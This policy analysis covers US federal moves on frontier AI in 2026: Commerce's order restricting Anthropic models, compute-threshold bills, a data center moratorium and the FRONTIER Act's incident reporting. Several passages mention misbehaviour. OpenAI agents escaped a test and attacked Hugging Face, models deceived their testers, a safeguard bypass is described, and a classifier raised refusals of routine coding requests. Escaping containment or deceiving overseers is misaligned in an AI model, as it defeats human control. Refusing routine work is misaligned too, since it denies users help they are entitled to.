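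Export control law applies most naturally to model weights, because they are the technology itself. In June 2026 the regulations still formally included the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for weights, though it was not enforced. That requirement would have been little use against Fable 5, because customers send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back without receiving the weights. A control on the weights would mainly have shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic, perhaps including some of those needed to fix the safeguards.

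The argument about outputs relies on BIS's definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not specify which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone make.

Commerce restricted access to the models, and the legal basis for that is weak. In June, BIS's website still carried its advisory opinions that remote use is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

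Commerce could answer that a model reveals its technology through distillation, since competitors can train their own models on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code (the version a computer runs), yet BIS's rules exclude object code from deemed exports. Commerce could say that distillation is easier and more common, but it would still be asking a court to accept a theory that its own rules reject for the nearest equivalent.

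In January 2026, the House also acted as though BIS lacked authority over remote access when it passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant it. The vote doesn't settle what existing law means, since only one chamber passed the bill and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. But BIS also seemed to doubt that it had the authority. When it restricted the rental of AI chips in November, it based the rule on shipments of the chips rather than on the claim that access is an export.

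### A license requirement by letter

Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately. The government had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in much the same way in April 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are used fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, where they concern particular customers, but a restriction on every foreigner was unprecedented.

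Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. This is a strange basis for cutting off Canadian users. The best defense is that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online, so an order limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. However, the same is true of any online service, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

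The second provision, ECRA's 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It helps the government more because it allows interim controls, such as notice to a particular person. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the action on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. His answer is easier to defend under the regulation than under the statute.

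A company that receives such a letter has few good ways to fight it. It can apply for a license, but the ordinary process can take 90 days, five times as long as the order lasted. It can appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, but for Anthropic this would have meant asking Kessler to overrule his boss, Lutnick. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, though a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution.

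Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, made that kind of argument in a lawsuit filed on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel. A judge can sometimes hear such a case anyway if the government is likely to repeat what it did, but this is hard to prove. Commerce may therefore be able to use short-lived letters repeatedly without ever having to defend its reading of the law.

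### The government's reasons

Commerce gave no specific security concern in its letter, so much of what is known about the government's case comes from David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters on June 30, describe a wider worry that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

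An emergency order was reasonable if Sacks is right about the danger, but Anthropic's tests suggest that he overstated it. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says that all eight could produce the demonstration that had alarmed the government. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government could easily repeat the test. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

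Officials could not be sure on June 12 how far the technique could be extended, since someone who finds a partial bypass may soon find a complete one. That was a fair reason to act quickly, but it better supports a pause of a few days for both sides to run tests than an order with no end date and no stated conditions for lifting it.

Some critics suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge threw out one designation in August, and an appeals court upheld the other in September. Defense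 Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to want it punished, so the security concern was probably genuine, even if some officials enjoyed the result.

A published standard for scoring bypasses would have made the order easier to judge. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic proposed these criteria after the event and had an interest in the result, but they are sensible, and Commerce has published no alternative.

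### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this. It also says OpenAI had "shared" the participants' names with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of about 20 companies. OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default," but went along because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

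No law required OpenAI to agree, but Commerce had just shown what it could do to a developer that refused a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days before, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Critics say the two cases amount to licensing without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it is worse than ordinary licensing because Commerce acted after customers had started to depend on the model and without any agreed threshold for danger. Just Security maintains that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose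 one without it. An informal request avoids that obstacle because, if the company agrees, there is no order for a court to review.

For the few companies at the frontier, the safe course is now to show the government each new model, wait for objections and limit the customers if asked. In practice, this is close to licensing, except that the company doesn't know the criteria and has no formal right of appeal. The administration can correctly reply that nobody has to apply for permission, and that it restricted one company for less than three weeks and asked another for a short delay. Two cases in one month hardly amount to a system. Both also involved models with unusually strong hacking abilities, so smaller developers can infer little from them.

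*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the Anthropic order as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. The public has not seen those standards. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. There is a good reason to keep the cyber benchmark secret, since it could show attackers what to aim for, but that reason does not apply to basic procedure, such as who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it.

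### What Congress has asked for

Members of both parties reacted cautiously to the June order. On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard and who would decide when access could return. They wanted answers by June 26.

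Five Democratic senators followed on August 3 with a letter to six officials, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked what legal authority the administration relies on when it informally tells a developer to change a model, and how a company can appeal. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though that reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. A better example in the letter was a company whose network OpenAI's models broke into during a July test. The company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. Government pressure could make such refusals more common, just as Anthropic's new classifier has already increased refusals of routine coding requests.

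None of these nine members led House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking, the main committees for export controls, so the administration was free to ignore their letters. When Kessler testified in July, he addressed only part of what the House members had asked.

The Remote Access Security Act would fix much of the legal weakness in Commerce's action by letting the department license remote access. But the Act sets no threshold for when a model is dangerous, sets no standard of evidence and creates no new way to appeal, so it would authorize the practice without addressing the critics' main objections.

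Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the OpenAI incident. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes it as part of a push to let the government shut down rogue models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader choice for Congress between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring the government to test certain models before release. Anthropic favored legislation before the order and still does. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

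Commerce could fix part of the problem without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, to cover models above a published technical threshold. Every developer would then know which models were covered and face the same rule. BIS would still have to persuade a court that access to a model is an export.

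## Bills on computing power and data centers inside the United States

No federal law requires a company to tell the government how much AI computing power it runs inside the United States. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could keep records of chips abroad but not of chips in the United States. The Biden administration tried to collect information on domestic computing power under an executive order in 2023. Since then, members of Congress have proposed bills to supervise domestic AI through its computing power, data centers or abilities, but none has passed either chamber.

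### The 2023 order and its thresholds

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required reports from companies that crossed any of three thresholds:

| Activity | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a general AI model | More than 10^26 operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in total |
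| Owning a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with fast internal links |

Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model cause harm. Cluster owners had to report "the existence and location of these clusters" and their total computing power, as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*.

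The training thresholds count the work in a whole training run, while the cluster threshold measures how fast the hardware can work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 can do at 16 bits. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so assume they reach 40 percent of their maximum speed:

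100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Together, these chips have a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, exactly the cluster threshold. A site at that threshold can train a model that takes 10^26 operations in about a month. A company with half as many chips could do the same training in 58 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

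The order also did not specify a bit length. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so 50,000 of them could reach the cluster threshold. About 22,000 of the newer B200s could also reach it. BIS's export rules avoid this problem because total processing performance (TPP) accounts for bit length.

### The reporting rule that BIS never finished

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey companies about the country's industrial capacity. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.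 Those with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data center, which would have made it harder for companies to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between buildings.

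The penalties were small for companies of this size. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully ignoring a survey carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. Republican critics also argued that Congress had not meant a law on wartime production to be used to supervise software. The legal criticism had some force, but quarterly reports from fifteen companies would have been a light burden and would have given officials basic facts that they otherwise have to estimate or request.

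BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In a June 2026 executive order, he asked developers to share certain models voluntarily, but that order does not replace the reports on clusters.

### Two bills on testing before release

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with four colleagues from both parties. It would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department to guard against the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill applied to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and were either broadly capable or meant for work in one of those fields. Their developers would have had to meet security standards during training and submit the model for review before release, and the office could have blocked the release.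 Companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power would also have had to report to the office and check their customers.

The bill covered the hardware, the training and the finished model. Its sponsors introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired, so it expired without a vote.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but puts the Energy Department in charge, a reasonable choice because the department's laboratories already run classified nuclear work and some of the world's fastest computers. Developers would have to take part in a testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights if the department asked. A company that released a covered model without complying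 would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

A fine of $1 million a day would matter more to a large developer than the fine in the 2023 scheme, but the Energy Department would first have to know which models are covered. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so without reports on clusters, the department would mostly have to trust the companies' own compute figures.

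### The data center moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced S. 4214, which would stop companies from building any AI data centers. The bill also went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

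The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It would also cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. If each modern AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 megawatts can run about 10,000 chips. This second test applies whether or not a site runs AI, so it could also cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather or nuclear research.

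Construction would have to stop on the day the bill became law, even at half-finished sites. So would "upgrading" an existing site, which probably includes replacing old chips with faster ones. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- protect electricity customers and the environment from new data centers, give affected communities a veto, ban subsidies and require union jobs.

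One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. In practice, only this last condition has legal force, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could end the moratorium without meeting any of the other conditions.

The bill's export section is broader than anything in the chip bills aimed at China. Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to every country without comparable laws. No country is likely to have laws on all these subjects, so the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China. Together with the moratorium, it would leave Nvidia's new AI chips with few lawful uses, because American companies could not put them in new or upgraded data centers and Nvidia could not sell them for AI data centers abroad. The ban addresses the common objection that a moratorium would only move construction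 overseas, but it would also nearly close the market for American AI chips, while Huawei would face no such limit.

The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, jobs and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or their computing power, so they would not replace what the 2023 order required. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fine or prison term for a company that keeps building.

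The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Similar ideas have more support at the state and local level. At least 12 states and several municipalities had their own proposals around the time Sanders introduced his bill, according to a count in *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*.

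### The superintelligence ban

Sanders's second bill applies to AI systems based on what they can do rather than the computing power behind them. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented it on September 23, 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

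A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban anyone from developing or deploying AI "superintelligence." Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction or to modify their own functions.

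People who violated the bans could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty," which presumably means forced dissolution.

These definitions could cover models already on the market. Current models match or beat skilled people at a wide range of mathematical, programming and writing tasks, and researchers have repeatedly caught models deceiving their testers. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, so the department would have to decide what range of abilities counts as "broad" and how much deception is enough to qualify. With prison terms this long, Congress should settle these questions itself. Developers also cannot always know what a model will be able to do before they train it, though they can calculate the planned training compute in advance.

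The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar presented it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress but reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares some of the sponsors' worries, praised them for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary." Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, having told the United Nations the day before that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

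### How well 10^26 operations identifies dangerous models

Governments base regulatory thresholds on training compute because it is one of the few relevant numbers a developer knows before a model exists. It also usually rises with a model's ability, and few companies can afford the largest training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended using it, provided that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

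Anthropic's recent figures show why that condition matters. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including the later stages of training. Some of these were among the most capable models available when they came out. Many used "considerably less," according to the text quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

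Those models would have needed no federal review under either of the Senate's testing bills. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more computing power. Commerce restricted both models in June 2026, so the threshold might still have covered the ones that worried officials most.

The threshold misses some capable models and will also cover many that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25, the European Union's threshold. The forecast predates Kaplan's figures and may be too high if other developers have become equally efficient. Regulators still face the choice Epoch AI describes, which is to cope with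 a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would cover fewer ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones.

Anthropic prefers to lower the 10^26 FLOPs threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10^25 since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, so the problem would not be confined to Anthropic, but McCandlish also says he does not know other developers' training figures.

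He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although the lower threshold would also cover smaller companies that are less able to afford compliance.

A lower threshold would weaken the link between models and clusters. The table shows how long it takes to reach each one, using the same assumptions as before:

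| Chips | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

Only the largest of these clusters meets the 2023 order's threshold. A regulator that wanted advance warning of a model trained with 10^25 operations would need reports on clusters a tenth that size, and there are many more of them. backslashN raises a similar worry about international agreements, many of which assume that inspectors need to watch only the biggest clusters.

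Training compute also doesn't reflect changes in a model's abilities after training. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computing power during a test. A model below the training threshold could therefore become more dangerous when its owner runs it on a large cluster.

Researchers and companies have suggested other measures, which work better in some ways:

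- **A moving threshold.** Kumar and Manning considered covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected this to add a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and an efficient model could still fall below the line.
- **Pretraining loss.** This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It falls when a model improves, whether the cause is more chips or better methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use it to set common limits on themselves. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later.
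- **Total computing power spent on improving AI.** Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit this sum across a company. Dividing one large run into many small ones would then gain the company nothing. However, somebody would have to decide which experiments count, and companies would have every reason to relabel them.

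The simplest improvement in a law would be to use two triggers. A company would have to report a model if its training compute passed a threshold, and test results would determine whether the model needed further review. A modest reporting threshold does little harm if it covers too many models, but a ban or license requirement at the same threshold could be expensive.

### Who oversees data centers now

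State and local governments make most decisions about data centers. Counties and cities control zoning, and state utility commissions decide how power companies serve large customers and who pays for new lines and plants. A 2025 Texas law, one of the stronger state laws, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets utilities cut their power when the grid is in danger. Utilities cannot use it to shut down a data center in response to what an AI model there is doing.

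The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale electricity and interstate transmission. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to write rules for connecting users that draw more than 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. The rules would move some of the states' authority to the federal government. Wright wanted to connect data centers faster, and the proposal did not concern AI safety.

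Other federal agencies handle parts of data center security. The Commerce Department can block the use of communications and computing equipment from adversary countries. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which includes several departments, can review foreign purchases of American companies and of land near sensitive sites. In May 2024, after a CFIUS review, Biden ordered the Chinese-owned company MineOne to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. CFIUS had learned of the purchase from a member of the public. Its powers depend on foreign ownership or control, so it has no general role when an American company builds a data center with American money.

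No federal agency licenses commercial AI data centers or checks how well their owners protect the model weights stored there. Congress has come closest to such oversight on military property and in military contracts.

### Data centers in the defense bills

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to write physical and digital security standards for contractors that develop or host AI for it. Section 1531 also added requirements for data centers on military bases to the Pentagon's high-performance computing plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

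The House went further in its bill for fiscal year 2027. Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, added a provision on commercial data centers built on land leased from the Pentagon. Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reports that the provision would bar the companies building them from installing or operating equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors and other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they are made. The Army warned that the ban could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment.

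A hidden flaw in a circuit board could let a foreign government spy on a data center inside an Army base. But much of the world's electronics production is in Asia, and a server contains parts from many suppliers, so a broad ban might force a company to redesign its equipment or build elsewhere. A ban limited to parts that can send or alter data would address most of the danger with less disruption.

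The House passed its bill with this provision on July 22, but neither the Senate Armed Services Committee's announcement nor the main news reports on the final text of December 8 mention it. As of December 9, it was therefore unconfirmed whether the final text includes the provision. In June, the House Armed Services Committee had rejected a separate amendment on data centers, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that House appropriators later that month added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations.

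All these provisions depend on the Pentagon's role as a landlord or customer, so they would not cover a company that trains a frontier model on its own land for private customers.

### Whether to oversee the buildings and chips

Federal oversight is practical because large data centers are few, expensive and hard to hide. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and the US government could ask American owners directly. Reports on the hardware would help officials find developers that had crossed a training threshold without disclosing it. They would also show where theft could do the most damage. Export controls would accomplish much less if the Chinese government could steal the weights of the best American models from a poorly guarded data center, and county zoning boards cannot prevent such theft.

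The speed of growth strengthens this case. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, it grows tenfold in under two years, about the length of one Congress. If officials began collecting information only after an emergency, their existing knowledge would be badly outdated.

The main objection to overseeing data centers is that a regulator can see how much computing power a company has but not what the company does with it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so most of the hardware a regulator counted would belong to others. Small, ordinary-looking sites also become more important as training becomes more efficient. Hardware oversight can show who has the means to build a powerful model, but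 it cannot replace testing the model.

A national list of sites, capacities and security weaknesses would be useful to spies and saboteurs, so the government would have to keep much of it secret. Companies fear, with some reason, that a reporting requirement could lead to a requirement to get a license before building. The Trump administration wants faster construction, and in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers.

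These objections apply most strongly to a moratorium or a building license, and much less to quarterly reports on large clusters or minimum security standards for sites that hold frontier model weights. Power plant operators already have to do more federal paperwork than those two measures would require, and nuclear plant operators far more.

Many people who want to stop a data center are worried about electricity bills, water or noise. Sanders's moratorium combines those complaints with the risk of human extinction, which broadens its support but makes it a poor way to address either. A data center's effect on its neighbors doesn't indicate how dangerous its models are. A quiet, efficient one that pays for its own power plant may hold the most dangerous model in the country. States and utilities are better placed to deal with the bills and the noise, but they lack the classified intelligence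 and the specialists to judge whether a foreign government is trying to steal what is on the servers.

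## The FRONTIER Act and other bills on frontier developers

The main House proposals of 2026 deal with AI models and their makers, not with hardware. They would require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish safety plans, submit to outside checks and report dangerous incidents. The sponsors have changed their minds more than once about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. California, New York and Illinois already have their own frontier safety laws.

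### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump's order on voluntary pre-release access. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text whose main safety duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, and violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft also included outside audits. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing center a permanent basis in law.

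In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

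On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, and that the new bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill also limits preemption to three subjects: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. But unlike the earlier text, it has no expiration date for preemption, so states would lose authority over these subjects permanently.

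### Who is covered and what they must report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company is a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly qualify as very large.

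| Duty | Frontier developers covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new or substantially changed model | All | At or before release |
| Report to Commerce on a critical safety incident | All | 72 hours |
| Public safety framework | Large and very large | One year after enactment, then yearly review |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large and very large | Every three months, unless Commerce agrees to another schedule |
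| Registration, including major owners | Large and very large | Yearly |
| Audit of compliance with the framework | Large and very large | Yearly |
| Assessment by a licensed evaluator | Very large | At least every six months |

A company that spends $5 billion on research but sells almost nothing would not count as "large." It would not need a safety framework, and if it never released its model, it would not need to publish a report on the model. It would still have to report incidents.

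Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. That is a poor fit for an industry in which training is becoming more efficient. If a covered company trained a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Act's duties would not apply to that model.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have escaped the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helped with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon. California's law uses nearly the same numbers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

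Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The sponsors introduced the bill in the same week that news broke of OpenAI's agents escaping a test and attacking Hugging Face. One sponsor, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the July text, OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on the third item, because nobody died and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The Act does not define "loss of control," and a company could argue it had kept control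 because it could still shut the agents down. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, sought in August to add language on containing models.

### Who checks the developers

The Act provides for two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly audit, in which an outside firm determines whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The Act bars the firm and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee from depending on the result. A developer that fully followed a weak framework could still pass the audit.

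For very large developers, an "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the plan is good enough. Commerce would license these evaluators, but each developer would choose and pay its own. Evaluators could therefore compete for business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Act's main protection is that Commerce must revoke an evaluator's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but revocation would usually come after the failure. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because people harmed by a model could sue its evaluator only for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

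The evaluators would apply an unusual standard. Protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

On a simple reading, the model passes. But many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of such a disaster for any benefit, especially when the developer collects much of that benefit and strangers bear most of the risk. Commerce could set stricter minimum requirements for the assessments, but it would have to reconcile them with this definition.

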